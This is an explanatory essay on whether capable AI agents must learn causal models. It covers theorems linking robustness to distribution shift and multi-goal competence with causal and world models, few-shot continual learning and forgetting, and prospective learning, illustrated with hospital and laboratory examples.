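This is the complete diagram of the hospital with all its probabilities, although the program never observed how ill anyone was.

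A program that relied on the hospital's raw records would predict that 60% of patients recover when nobody gets the drug. It would leave the beds unbooked and score 0.45, when booking them would have scored 0.55. Its regret would be 0.10, because it didn't account for the confounder.

### Agents that make mistakes

Real agents have some regret, so they may switch a little too early or too late. If the program's regret is at most 0.05 under every shift, its switch in the first case can fall between q = 0.73 and q = 0.81. The observer's estimate then lies between 0.62 and 0.68 for the 65% recovery rate and between 0.42 and 0.48 for the 45% rate. These ranges don't overlap, so the observer can still be sure that the drug helps.

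In general, when the regret is small, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to it. The observer may miss weak causal arrows, but will not add false ones. Richens and Everitt also simulated 1,000 random environments, each with one yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which affected the other. Even when they allowed a regret of 30% of the gap between the two decisions' average scores, their method found the direction of the arrow about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

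They also proved the converse. Anyone with an approximately correct causal model can work out low-regret decisions for every such shift, and for any other score that depends on the same variables. The ability to adapt and the causal model therefore determine each other. This kind of adaptation is rung 2 of Pearl's ladder, described in terms of what an agent can do, and doesn't add a new rung.

Here, "learned a causal model" means only that someone could compute the model from the agent's decisions under all the shifts. The agent does not have to store a diagram or consult one when it decides.

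### Why the hierarchy theorem still holds

The best decision when everyone is treated is a fact about an intervention, so by watching decisions the observer starts with a small part of rung 2 and recovers the rest of it. Richens and Everitt call such a part "L2-complete", where L2 is their label for rung 2. The proof therefore doesn't conflict with the hierarchy theorem, which almost always rules out climbing from rung 1 to rung 2.

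The theorem also doesn't specify how the agent came to make good decisions. If its training data don't determine the causal structure, and its designers add no assumptions that do, no training method can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. Suppose a program has learned from past records to guess the espresso machine's boiler pressure from its barometer. If someone forces the needle to zero and tells the program, it should ignore the reading. But the same records would fit a machine in which the reading causes the pressure, where the right guess would be zero. A program that reliably handles this shift must have got the direction of causation from something other than the records.

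The theorem's weakest point, as a claim about real agents, is the large set of shifts it assumes they can handle. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. To make good decisions there immediately, she needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases affect the symptoms. This is plausible, but the ward is only one shift, and the theorem requires an agent to cope with every possible intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that an agent robust to fewer shifts may have only part of the causal model.

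Later work relaxed other assumptions. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions that change the agent's surroundings, a setting that includes most of reinforcement learning. The 2026 paper studies agents that aren't told which situation they are in. Such an agent sees only its own history, so whatever it knows about the world must be in its memory.

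### Why the result stops at rung 2

The hospital's no-harm and independent-scores models predict the same result for every intervention, so the best booking decisions are the same in both. An observer could therefore watch a zero-regret program forever without learning which model is true.

The observer recovers a causal Bayesian network, made up of a diagram and the probabilities of each variable given its direct causes. It lacks the equations needed for counterfactuals (rung 3). *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) finds the same limit for agents whose regret is low only on average. Their behaviour reveals the effects of interventions, but answering counterfactual questions requires an explicit structural causal model.

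### Agents that pursue many goals

An agent can also face new goals while the world stays the same. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent good at a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned to predict its environment.

The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. A transition probability is the probability of a next state, given the current state and the agent's action, and a world model is a table of these probabilities. An agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. With δ = 0.1, it achieves each goal at least 90% as often as the best agent would.

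The proof again uses a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot can attempt a repair that works 60% of the time, and it has a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press button A and then have the repair work at most k times in 50 attempts, or press button B and then have it work more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the repair works, so it should press the button that goes with the more likely outcome. That is B for k up to 29 and A from 30 onwards. The switch at 30 out of 50 reveals the probability of 0.6.

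For a transition with probability P, the error in the recovered value is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where n is the number of steps in the longest goals that the agent can handle. The 50 repairs make up a goal with 101 steps, so with δ = 0.1 the error is at most 0.07. With 10,001 steps it is at most 0.007. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one would then give an error of at most 0.022. Long-term competence therefore requires an accurate model even when the agent often fails.

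The result leaves two important gaps. The error can be large compared with the probability of a rare event, so an agent may be competent without knowing much about such events. Agents that optimize only for the next step don't need a world model at all. A doctor who always chooses the drug most likely to work today needs to know which drug is best, but not how often each one works.

Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one small artificial environment. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) formalises the general problem that an agent's behaviour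 alone doesn't identify the true world model if the agent is competent at only some goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a robot in the repair example that picked its button by coin flip would bet on the right side half of the time, so it would always do at least half as well as the best robot without knowing anything about the repair. Cifuentes also showed that much simpler goals are enough. The repair goal covers every possible order of successes and failures in 50 attempts, about 10¹⁵ sequences, while the new proof needs only goals that offer a choice between two sequences.

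A table of transition probabilities answers questions about what happens when the agent acts, so it contains some but not all rung 2 knowledge. Suppose a patient's infection and fever both change overnight. The table gives the chance of each combination tomorrow for every drug the agent could give today. It doesn't show whether the infection causes the fever or the fever causes the infection. The agent can plan its own treatments perfectly without knowing this, but it can't predict what would happen if a nurse found a new way to bring the fever down.

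Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new surroundings requires strictly more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals, and that this hints at an "agential version of Pearl's causal hierarchy". There is support for both requirements of a hierarchy. A causal model good enough for all shifts is also good enough for all goals in the same environment (containment), while the fever example shows that the reverse fails (strictness). This is still only a hint, because the 2024 theorem covers single decisions that don't affect the surroundings, and the 2025 theorem covers long sequences of actions that do.

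### Agents trained without causal rules

These proofs show what a capable agent must know, but not whether ordinary training can produce one. Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) gave some earlier evidence that it can in *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*. They trained a neural network with a memory on many small causal puzzles, using only rewards. Each puzzle had a different causal diagram, so memorising answers was useless and the network had to learn how to learn, which is what "meta" means here. During testing, its connections were frozen, so it could learn about a new puzzle only through its memory.

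Each puzzle had five variables, one of them always hidden. Each variable was the sum of its causes, each weighted +1 or −1, plus random noise. The agent had four steps to gather information. In the quiz, the environment set one visible variable to −5 and showed the agent which one. The agent then picked a variable and received its value as a reward. Picking at random earned −1.25 on average, and just avoiding the variable set to −5 earned about 0. To do better, the agent had to predict how the change would spread. Dasgupta and colleagues kept 408 of the 59,049 possible diagrams for testing, none of which had the same structure as a training diagram.

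The quiz resembles the situation in the 2024 theorem, since the agent knows the shift and its choice doesn't affect the variables. Dasgupta and colleagues compared agents that received three kinds of information:

- **Observations.** The agent saw cases in which a variable of its choice happened to equal 5. It earned more than the best possible player who used only correlations (p = 0.00006). The advantage appeared only when the variable set in the quiz had causes of its own, which is when seeing and doing differ.
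- **Interventions.** The agent could set a variable to 5 itself. Overall this made little difference (p = 0.06), but it helped clearly when the variable set in the quiz shared a hidden cause with another variable (p = 0.00001).
- **Counterfactuals.** The quiz asked which variable would have been highest in the previous step if the environment had set a different variable, with the same random noise. This agent earned more than the one with interventions (p = 0.00002), but only when several variables had the same highest expected value, so that the noise decided between them.

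The agent's success with observations doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem either. During training, its rewards depended on interventions in a vast number of other puzzles. Also, arrows in the puzzles ran only from lower-numbered variables to higher-numbered ones. An agent could learn this rule once and then know the direction of every arrow it met, which observations alone usually don't determine.

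The counterfactual result also depends on the design. Because the noise is added, an agent that knows the arrows can work out how much of each value came from noise. If two variables had the values 0.1 and −0.1, and neither the original nor the imagined intervention affects them, they would have kept those values, so the first is the better pick. The experimenters could check the answer because they reused the noise. These differences were also small, since the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, compared with interventions that set variables to 5 or −5.

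The agents ranked in the same order on puzzles with six variables, which have about 14 million possible diagrams. In puzzles where effects were not simple sums, the agent that could intervene still did much better than those that could only observe. Agents that chose their own interventions also beat agents that intervened at random.

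## Few-shot continual learning and causal models

The agents in Richens and Everitt's theorem adapt to a change without new training. Most learners get some data after a change, but often very little before the next one. A doctor who moves to a new hospital every few years has to learn about each hospital's patients from a few weeks of cases and still remember what she learned at the others. Few-shot continual learning is the machine version of this task.

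### Too few examples, too much forgetting

Suppose a new hospital gives the drug to five patients and leaves five others untreated, choosing by coin flip. The drug works as before, so 65% of patients recover with it and 45% without it. There is still a 37% chance that the treated group does no better than the untreated group. The coin flip produces rung 2 data, so this risk comes from the small sample rather than from confounding. The hierarchy theorem describes what remains undetermined even with complete knowledge of a rung, and ten patients provide far less than that. A learner can do well on so few cases only by using knowledge from elsewhere.

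The second difficulty is catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, point out that the usual training procedure scores a network only on its current task, so it does not penalize the network for forgetting earlier ones. *TFGN* (2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that researchers trained on prose, then on Python code, then on mathematics. When they then gave it a prose prompt, it produced Python.

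Learning from few examples and retaining earlier knowledge are harder to do together, because learning a lot from one example takes a large change to the weights, and large changes do the most damage to what the model has already learned.

### An argument from survival

In the short research note *Executive Function*, Lengerich and Lengerich (2021) derive the task of few-shot continual learning from what an animal needs to stay alive. Their agent receives a stream of unlabeled perceptions, so it can check its predictions only against what comes next. Natural selection removes the agents that fare badly. Because the world changes and data is hard to gather, the survivors must learn from a few cases.

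The basic quantity is prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it perceived. Reward has no separate place in this picture. It is one kind of prediction error, which evolution has made the agent attend to. Lengerich and Lengerich then redefine executive function, the psychologists' term for setting goals, planning and controlling impulses, as the choice of which errors to attend to:

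total error = Σ_i a_i × error_i

where a_i is the weight on the i-th prediction. A student who ignores her phone during an exam has put nearly all the weight on the gap between the essay she planned and the one on the page.

To predict well in a changing world, the agent needs a world model, and they argue that its representations must be sparse, compositional and causal. Sparse means most entries are zero, so experience breaks up into separate items, much like words. Compositional means the agent can take items apart and recombine them. It can do this in time, as when "make tea" becomes boiling water, adding leaves and pouring, or in abstraction, as when "x = y" becomes "when x is 1, y is 1; when x is 2, y is 2".

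According to Lengerich and Lengerich, a causal model must be sparse and compositional, but these properties aren't enough to make it causal. The claim that they are necessary is too strong if "causal" has Pearl's meaning. The neural causal models of Xia and colleagues can match any structural causal model on all three rungs, and the proof doesn't require their internal activity to be sparse. A weaker, more plausible claim is that a learner that already has separate concepts for doctors, drugs and fevers has less to learn, because it only needs to find out how they connect.

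### Where Pearl's rungs come in

In their note, Lengerich and Lengerich call a world model causal if it can "accurately model interventions and counterfactuals", a criterion they take from Pearl. They illustrate it with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Their question about an intervention is "Does sunlight catalyse the production of ATP in plants?" Their counterfactual question is whether sunlight would affect ATP production without ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the molecule. They would say that a model has learned a causal model of a topic if it can answer many such questions about it.

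Both questions can be read as rung 2 on Pearl's ladder, since a biologist could block the enzyme, switch on a lamp and measure the ATP. A rung 3 question would be whether this particular leaf, which made plenty of ATP this morning, would have made as much with the enzyme blocked. The note treats a counterfactual as an intervention that didn't happen, which blurs the distinction between rungs 2 and 3, but its argument doesn't depend on that distinction. Lengerich and Lengerich use Pearl's upper rungs as the standard that world models must meet. They don't number rungs themselves or propose few-shot continual learning as a fourth.

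### Contrast, hindsight and hypothesis tests

An agent could learn a causal model from a handful of cases partly by gathering contrasting data. For example, people at a noisy party turn their heads to see the speaker's lips, and people in a difficult situation phone a friend for a second opinion. Someone who doesn't know what sunlight is would ask about that before asking about ATP.

These examples mix observation and intervention, which Pearl separates. Turning your head changes what you observe without affecting the speaker. It is like looking up severity in the nurses' notes, which adds a variable to rung 1 data. In the hospital example, that happens to be the variable the adjustment formula needs. Assigning the drug by coin flip is an intervention. Either can help a learner, but only the coin flip removes confounding that nobody has thought of.

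The second part is hindsight summarisation. By the note's estimate, the human eye alone takes in at least 7 gigabytes a second, far too much to learn from directly. So after an event, the agent uses its memory and existing knowledge to make a short summary, which is both training data and a new prediction to check. For example, a doctor might write in the evening that "the drug seems to fail in patients who arrive with a high fever", then check this against the next day's patients.

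Lengerich and Lengerich suppose that the missing knowledge comes from evolution or earlier training, which has already shaped the network to learn easily from inputs in certain forms. A good summary puts the new case into such a form, which they compare to finding the right prompt for a language model. Most of the efficiency of few-shot learning then comes from this earlier shaping.

The last part is hypothesis testing, in which the agent predicts, collects a contrasting case, summarises the mismatch, trains on the summary, imagines alternatives and predicts again. Lengerich and Lengerich see this loop as the scientific method. They add that an agent with too little prediction error seeks more, which is one explanation of curiosity.

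The note contains no experimental results. It cites suggestive findings from psychology, such as that making predictions before reading improves learning, but states that these are correlations and that the proposed mechanism is a hypothesis. It gives forgetting much less attention than scarce data. To address forgetting, it draws on an older theory in which the hippocampus stores new experiences quickly and the neocortex learns from them slowly, by replaying them among other memories.

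### Asking a model why

A follow-up paper, *Contrastive Distillation Is a Sample-Efficient Self-Supervised Loss Policy for Transfer Learning* (Lengerich, Synnaeve et al., 2022), ran an experiment to test whether learning explanations along with answers helps a model on a different task. The student was T5-3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and the teacher was a version of GPT-3.

The experiments used two sets of questions. bAbI has very short stories with questions such as what Mary is carrying, and Com2Sense has everyday statements to judge as plausible or not. The student was trained on only 100 examples from one set, then tested on the other without further training. The teacher produced 1,000 explanations by answering the question "Why?", sometimes with the correct answer provided and sometimes without. Contrastive distillation is the paper's term for turning what a model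 knows into text, in this case the explanations, that is informative about both the old task and the new one.

One student learned only the answers, a second learned to write an explanation before the answer, and a third could also look up explanations stored in a memory. The scores below measure how close an answer is to the correct one, on a scale from about −2 to 1.

| Trained on | Tested on | Answers only | With explanations | With explanations and memory |
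|---|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI | bAbI | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| bAbI | Com2Sense | −1.62 | −1.26 | −1.08 |
| Com2Sense | Com2Sense | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Com2Sense | bAbI | −1.31 | −0.79 | −0.65 |

Explanations made no real difference on the task the student had trained on but helped on the new one. Even so, the scores on new tasks are all far below zero, and some of the gain may come from producing a sentence at all. When asked whether going to bed early before an early start was plausible, the student without explanations produced a row of placeholder symbols. Lengerich and colleagues also tried a baseline that put a few examples in T5-3B's prompt, and it did no better than noise.

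They also define a more causal representation as one that holds up better under counterfactual interventions, but the experiment contains no interventions. They did not return to the first task after the student had learned a second, so the experiment covers scarce data and one change of task but does not test forgetting.

### Prompts, weights and size

Learning from the prompt failed for T5-3B but is now routine. It also avoids forgetting, because the weights never change. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, compared it with training on invented facts, for example, that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. With the fact in its prompt, a small open model answered 91% of questions about it acceptably, compared with 4% without it.

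Writing the facts into the weights worked much less well. O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on twenty facts, one after another, and then asked about the first nineteen. The model answered 1% correctly when trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, and 46% when trained on 24 varied examples per fact. They graded these answers more strictly than those behind the 91% figure. A further experiment showed that accuracy depended on how the model learned the later facts. Varied examples for those raised accuracy on an earlier fact by about 38 points, while varied examples for the earlier fact itself made no clear difference.

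A prompt lasts only as long as the conversation and holds a limited amount of text. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* lists ways around these limits. A model can write notes for itself, including short causal generalisations about its tasks. Writing notes is close to hindsight summarisation. The model can also look up old documents or train on what it learned in a conversation. The essay leaves open whether such methods are enough.

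Some forgetting is temporary. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a network on two sets of invented biographies and then on new people whose answers overlapped with only one set. Its recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though those biographies never reappeared, and then slowly declined. They argue that the new facts first push all the stored ones in the same direction, which hides them without scrambling them, and that the network undoes this shift once it has learned the new facts. They attribute the slow decline to lasting damage to individual facts. A test taken straight after training can make the loss look much worse than it is.

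Researchers disagree about whether making models larger solves the problem of forgetting. The essay argues that large pretrained models forget much less than the small networks in older studies, because companies train them in several very different stages and what they learn in the early stages survives. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey, calls forgetting the central obstacle and describes it as worse at the scale of large language models.

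Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Forgetting in Language Models* that forgetting depends on how much spare room a model has. They trained one small model on 17,000 words or word pieces per parameter, which filled it up, so it could then improve its Spanish only by losing English. A model trained on 20 per parameter could improve its Spanish and keep its English when they used replay, in which the model generates text from its own memory and the training penalises any change in its predictions on that text. In a model that learned four simple tasks in a row, such as adding and sorting digits, replay eliminated forgetting. So learning doesn't have to cause forgetting, but companies often train small models for very long because they are cheap to run, and those models have the least spare room.

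Meta-learning addresses both difficulties, learning from few examples and forgetting earlier tasks, by making them part of the training. Irie and Lake describe training a network on many short episodes. In each episode, the network sees a few labelled pictures for one task, then a few for another, and then has to classify new pictures from both. Forgetting the first task lowers its score. The method they describe gives the network a fixed-size memory, so it must learn what to keep. Dasgupta and colleagues used the same approach for causal puzzles, but the approach itself is not causal. Its main limitation is that a network trained this way will probably fail on problems very unlike the ones it practised on, and people have to design the practice.

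### BabyTheorist

*BabyTheorist* (Baek, Baek and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether a learner can build up reusable knowledge by watching. Each observation is a pair of small coloured grids, before and after a hidden program changes something, for instance by rotating one object and then moving it left. The learner is not told which operations exist or which pairs share a program.

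There are eight levels, each with longer programs than the last. At every level the learner trains on 250,000 pairs and is then tested on 10,000 tasks. Each task shows two to five pairs made by one program, along with a new starting grid, and the learner must produce the resulting grid exactly. It must score 80% to move on. The learner also takes each test before training for that level, and skips the training if it passes. This rewards learners whose earlier knowledge carries over to harder cases.

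None of the seven systems that Baek and colleagues compared passed Level 2. The best, NEO, explains each change as a sequence of reusable steps, and passed Level 1 only in the versions with a single object. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, scored between 51% and 64% at Level 1 without training on the observations. A program that received the list of operations in advance passed all eight levels of the simplest version, so discovering the operations is a large part of the difficulty there. The same program failed Level 1 in the hardest version.

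In one of its mistakes, NEO changed the rightmost object when it should have changed the first in reading order. Both rules pick the same object in each of the two example pairs, so the examples alone don't show which rule is correct. But no program in that version of the benchmark selects the rightmost object, so a learner that had picked up this convention from its 250,000 observations would have needed only the two examples.

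BabyTheorist provides 250,000 pairs, so only its exams are few-shot. Later exams still include short programs, and a learner that forgot them would lose points. But the score doesn't separate forgetting from never having learned. The before picture always comes first, so the direction of causation is never in doubt. Baek and colleagues name the link to discovering causal mechanisms as a next step.

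### Learning what stays the same

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026) proposes a different approach, in which a continual learner keeps patterns that hold across different environments and discounts those that hold in only one. His main example is abstract, but a hospital ward can illustrate it. Suppose bacteria cause a fever, the fever causes a thermometer reading, and we want to predict the fever from the bacteria count and the reading. Let e be the spread of the bacteria count, and also of everything else that affects the fever, while the thermometer's own error always has a spread of 1.

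The best rule that uses only the bacteria count gives it a weight of 1 in every ward. The best rule that uses both gives the thermometer a weight of e²/(e² + 1), which is 0.9 in the first ward, where e is 3, and 0.01 in the second, where e is 0.1. The two-variable rule from the first ward has an average squared error of 0.9 there, compared with 9 for the bacteria count alone. In the second ward, the same rule has an error of 0.81, compared with 0.01 for the bacteria count alone. Ordinary training on the first ward would reject the bacteria-only rule, even though it is the causal rule and holds in every ward.

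Lopez-Paz suggests that the environments for continual learning could be unrelated groups of users. They shouldn't be periods of time, because a learner would then discard everything that is truly new. He offers no experiments and acknowledges only limited evidence that an earlier training method built on this principle beat ordinary training.

If every hospital had the same mix of patients and treated 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, the raw recovery rate at each would be 0.50 with the drug and 0.60 without it. This pattern would be stable, but it would wrongly suggest that the drug reduces recovery. Stability is evidence of causation only if the environments differ in the right respects, and knowing which respects those are takes some causal knowledge.

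### Does the ability need a causal model?

Few-shot continual learning does not in general require causal representations, although Lengerich and Lengerich hold that learning in a fast-changing world does. A network can learn to recognise new handwritten characters from a few examples each, and remember the old ones, without representing what would happen if somebody changed anything. The same is true of memorising that Zorvathine melts in the cold. A fixed structural causal model of the hospital is enough to answer every question about it on all three rungs, but it learns nothing. Since neither the ability nor the model guarantees the other, few-shot continual learning isn't a rung above or below Pearl's.

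A causal model can still help a learner adapt to new conditions without forgetting old ones. Suppose a second hospital has the same kinds of patients, but its doctors treat half of the severe cases and half of the mild ones. The raw recovery rates there are 0.65 with the drug and 0.45 without it. A learner that knows only the first hospital's rates of 0.50 and 0.60 has to replace both numbers, and so forgets the first hospital. A learner with the causal model changes only the part about how doctors prescribe. It keeps its recovery rates for severe and mild cases, and it needs no data from new patients to know that the drug helps.

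This works only if the model is roughly right and the mechanisms change separately. Lengerich and Lengerich remark that even inaccurate causal models are useful, since people got by with rough ideas about gravity long before Newton. That is true of falling objects, where people quickly see that a guess is wrong, but a learner with only five patient files can rarely tell that its causal diagram is wrong.

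How much the learner needs a causal model depends on how much data it gets after each change and how varied the changes are. If it gets no data and must handle every possible intervention, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that it needs a causal model. If it gets a few examples and the kinds of change are familiar, what it learned from earlier tasks can be enough without one.

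## Prospective learning, or learning for a changing future

A few-shot continual learner adapts after its surroundings change. When the change is predictable, a learner could prepare for it instead. For example, a hospital that gets more severe cases every winter can order extra beds in November.

In January 2022 the Future Learning Collective, a group of neuroscientists and machine learning researchers based mostly at Johns Hopkins University, proposed putting this kind of preparation at the centre of research on intelligence. Their white paper, *Prospective Learning: Back to the Future* (Vogelstein, Verstynen and colleagues, 2022), distinguishes retrospective learning, which assumes that the future will resemble the past, from prospective learning, which assumes that it will differ in partly predictable ways. After seeing labelled pictures of some objects, a retrospective learner can name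 the same objects in new pictures. A prospective learner should also cope with new kinds of objects and use them for new goals.

They argue that the situations that matter most to an animal, such as mortal danger or the choice of a mate, tend to be rare and new. Machines also fail in such situations, as when a self-driving car trained in cities does not recognise a lorry crossing a country road.

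### The four abilities

Vogelstein and colleagues define prospective learning by four abilities: continual learning, constraints, curiosity and causal estimation.

Continual learning here means that new learning should improve old skills and make future ones easier to learn, as well as avoid catastrophic forgetting. For example, someone who learns to play Mozart and then practises arpeggios will play Mozart better and find Bach easier.

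Constraints are built-in assumptions that narrow the search for a rule. Newly hatched chicks, for instance, already divide what they see into objects. Every learner needs some constraints, because for any learning method and any fixed amount of data there is a distribution on which the method does arbitrarily badly. A method can be efficient only on some family of problems, which its constraints determine.

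Curiosity has the meaning given earlier, with the emphasis on information that will be useful later.

Causal estimation, an idea the white paper takes from Pearl, means learning which events cause others. Causal knowledge remains useful in the future because mechanisms tend to persist when correlations change. For example, a Covid treatment that acts on the mechanism of the disease is likely to work against new variants.

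### From classical to prospective risk

The white paper expresses the difference between the two kinds of learning as changes to one formula, for the expected risk, which is a learner's average loss. Let h be the rule that a learner forms from n training examples, X an input, Y the right answer, and ℓ the loss when the rule's answer is h(X). In classical machine learning,

E_classical = ∫_train ∫_test ℓ(h(X), Y) dP(X, Y) dP((X, Y)ⁿ)

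The inner integral averages over all the new cases the rule might be applied to, and the outer one averages over all the training sets the learner might have received. Both use the same distribution P, so a rule for predicting recovery that was trained on one hospital's records is scored on the same kinds of patients, treated by doctors with the same habits.

The second version is for learning "out of distribution", or OOD:

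E_OOD = ∫_train ∫_test ℓ_test(h(X), Y) dP_test dP_train

The training and test cases can now come from different distributions, and the loss can change as well, so a rule can be trained in one hospital and scored in another. But the formula does not connect the two distributions or order them in time, so minimising this risk does not require a learner to remember anything.

The prospective version supplies the connection:

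E_prospective = ∫_past ∫_future ℓ_future(do(h(X)), Y) dP_future|past dP_past

The distribution of future cases now depends on what happened in the past. If severe cases have risen every winter, another rise is likely, so a learner benefits from remembering the earlier rises. Future cases can depend on events from any time in the past, so data from last winter can be more useful than data from last week.

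The other change is the do-operator, which makes the loss depend on what happens when the learner acts on its rule. Suppose the loss is 1 for each patient who fails to recover. Based on the hospital's raw records, the risk is 0.50 for treating everyone and 0.40 for treating no one. With the do-operator, the risks are 0.35 and 0.55, so treating everyone becomes the better rule. The do-operator makes the formula a rung 2 quantity, and nothing in it comes from rung 3.

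The constraints limit the search by requiring the learner, its rules and the possible distributions to come from restricted sets, since the problem is otherwise intractable or even uncomputable. The final formula has no symbol for curiosity, which Vogelstein and colleagues describe as maximising relevant information about the world. They admit that this quantity is hard to evaluate.

### What the animal evidence can show

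One of the white paper's main examples is the western scrub-jay, a bird that hides food for later, remembers where it hid it, and stops using places where weather spoils the food or competitors steal it. Other examples include bonobos and orangutans that make tools and carry them for later use, and octopuses that learn which object to choose by watching another octopus. Bees, with fewer than a million neurons, learn which unfamiliar flower colours go with rich nectar. The ancestors of insects, molluscs and vertebrates separated about 500 million years ago, so Vogelstein and colleagues conclude that prospective learning is either very old or evolved several times.

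However, a jay doesn't need foresight to abandon a hiding place that thieves have found. It could value a place less each time food disappears from it. This is retrospective learning, and it works because thieves behave the same way from one day to the next. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper about how language models represent possible futures, makes the general point that stored values or habits can produce behaviour that suits the future, so such behaviour doesn't prove that an agent simulated the future before choosing. To distinguish stored values or habits from simulation, an experiment needs a case where past rewards and future needs favour different choices, such as when a jay doesn't want a food now but will want it tomorrow.

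The evidence for the four abilities also comes from different species. The white paper illustrates constraints with food hiding, and curiosity with rats that explore new surroundings without reward. For causal estimation, it cites animals that learn that A leads to B and B leads to C, then infer that A leads to C. Vogelstein and colleagues note that causal reasoning in animals is often hard to distinguish from association, and that nobody had yet carefully measured the four abilities together.

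*Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) reports, from behaviour and computer models, that people working through a series of tasks form reusable building blocks with later tasks in mind. This explains their choices better than the assumption that they summarise the tasks they have already seen.

### A learner that ignores the date

In 2023 the Collective published a revision, *Prospective Learning: Principled Extrapolation to the Future*, which dropped the list of four abilities and focused on change over time. In its main example, two tasks alternate forever, and no single rule works well for both.

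Suppose a hospital laboratory uses two machines on alternate days, and one of them is wired backwards. On odd days, 90% of patients with a positive result are ill and 90% of those with a negative result are healthy. On even days, 90% of patients with a positive result are healthy and 90% of those with a negative result are ill. Half of the patients are ill, and half of the results are positive.

| Rule for diagnosing patients | Correct on odd days | Correct on even days | Overall |
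|---|---|---|---|
| Positive means ill | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Positive means healthy | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Everyone is ill | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Whichever rule worked best yesterday | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Check the date, then choose the rule | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Every fixed rule is right half the time, because the share of patients it gets wrong on odd days is the share it gets right on even days. More data can't change this. *Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, 2024) uses the same construction to prove that a learner that ignores time can do no better than guessing.

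Updating the rule quickly doesn't solve the problem either. The 2023 revision reports a simulation in which two tasks with opposite labels alternated every 500 steps. One learner kept adjusting to new data, and its error jumped at every switch, then fell as it unlearned the previous task. Another learner, which fitted all past data at once, learned the first task but failed completely at the second.

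A good continual learner would remember both rules and switch to the right one after a few wrong diagnoses, whereas a prospective learner would switch before the first patient arrived.

### Definitions and theorems

To measure this, De Silva and colleagues define the prospective risk at time t as the long-run average loss over all later times, given the data so far:

R_t(h) = E[ lim sup_{τ→∞} (1/τ) Σ_{s=t+1}^{t+τ} ℓ(s, h_s(X_s), Y_s) | data up to t ]

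Here h is a sequence of rules, one for each time s. The upper limit, lim sup, is defined even when the average never settles. A family of processes is *strongly learnable* if some learner, given enough data, almost certainly gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk. It is *weakly learnable* if some learner almost certainly beats guessing by a fixed margin.

The difference appears if the laboratory's machines can also return an unclear result and only the meaning of unclear results changes from day to day. A learner that ignores the date can then do better than guessing, but it will always get about half of the unclear cases wrong.

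The main theorem shows that a learner that chooses the sequence of rules with the lowest error on past data will approach the lowest possible risk under two conditions. The available sequences must include some that come arbitrarily close to the best, and a sequence's average error on past data must become a reliable guide to its long-run future error. The second condition rules out a laboratory that rewires its machines without warning. For a process that repeats every T steps, the amount of data needed grows at most in proportion to T.

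Even a perfect model cannot predict some processes far ahead. For example, if a process has two states and switches between them with probability 0.9 at each step, the best forecast is right 90% of the time one step ahead, 66% five steps ahead and 55% ten steps ahead. Averaged over the whole future, the lowest possible error is one half, which is no better than guessing. If each step counts only 0.9 times as much as the one before it, the lowest possible error is 0.357, so forecasting does better than guessing.

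The 2023 revision conjectures that learning problems fall into three classes: those that a conventional learner can solve, those that are learnable only prospectively, and those that nobody can learn. The first two look like a hierarchy, because an unchanging problem is a special case of a changing one and the laboratory problem is in the second class but not the first. However, they differ in the role of time rather than causation. To diagnose patients by date, a learner needs only P(y | x, t), the probability of each answer given the input and the time, which is a rung 1 quantity. A learner whose predictions don't affect the data can therefore be fully prospective in this sense while staying on rung 1.

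### Experiments

De Silva and colleagues give a neural network the time as an extra input, encoded as 50 numbers that rise and fall at different frequencies. They tested it on handwritten digits and small photographs, with four tasks that rotated every 10 steps. The same image could need a different label in each task. For example, the fourth class of images had the label 4 in the first task and 1 in the second. Guessing gives an error of 0.742. The network with the time input came close to the lowest possible error, while three methods for changing data that did not use the time stayed far above it. On the photographs, feeding in the time alongside the image instead of near the network's output raised the error by almost 0.2, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a particular network will work.

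They also tested two small language models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, on sequences of zeros and ones. The models didn't predict any better as they saw more of a sequence. But they also failed when asked to generate random digits with 75% ones, so the result is weak evidence about foresight and no evidence about today's far stronger models.

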